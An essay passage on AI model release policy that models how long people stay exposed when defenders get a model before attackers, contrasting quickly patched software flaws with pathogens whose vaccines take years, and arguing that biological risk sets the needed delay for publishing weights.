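Suppose defenders get a model some days before attackers do, and both begin work as soon as they have it. If *H* is the defenders' head start, *A* is the time attackers need to prepare an attack, and *D* is the time defenders need to develop a remedy and get it to most people at risk, then

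days of exposure = *D* − *A* − *H*, or zero if that is negative.

As an illustration, an attack on a software flaw might take one day to build, while the patch takes 14 days to write (the Glasswing average) and most users install it in another 14. An attacker might need six months to make a pathogen, while a vaccine takes three years to develop, test, manufacture and give to enough people. All of these numbers except the Glasswing average are hypothetical.

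| Defenders' head start | Exposure to the software flaw | Exposure to the pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 days | 915 days |
| Two weeks | 13 days | 901 days |
| Four months | None | 795 days |

In the software case, a four-month head start, the low end of AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, removes the exposure completely. In the pathogen case, it leaves people exposed for more than two years. To protect them fully, the developer would have to keep the weights private for about two and a half years after giving the model to defenders, assuming nobody else published an equivalent.

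A programmer can copy a patch to a million computers at almost no cost, but each dose of a vaccine has to be made and given to someone. Vaccine trials also take time, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the participants. Giving a model to ten times as many biologists might produce more candidate vaccines, but it would not shorten that wait by anything like a factor of ten. Amodei's biology example relies on this asymmetry, which is a much better argument against publication than anything in the cybersecurity evidence.

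The formula leaves out that a biological attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which a model can't supply by itself. These requirements may make attacks very rare, but when an attack could kill a great many people and the remedy takes years, even a small increase in its probability can outweigh a large benefit to researchers.

The first column doesn't describe all software either. Some medical devices and industrial machines run for decades and are difficult to update, so a flaw can remain unfixed for years. A short delay before publishing the flaw does little to protect people who depend on these machines, and the owner may have to disconnect them or add other defences.

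Having an image generator doesn't help the victim of a fake nude picture. By contrast, a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, because both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it.

All of a general-purpose model's abilities are in the same set of weights, so a developer can't publish the part that helps hospitals secure their networks and withhold the part that might help someone make a virus. The developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. If that doesn't work, how long the release must be delayed to be safe depends on the field where the remedy takes longest.
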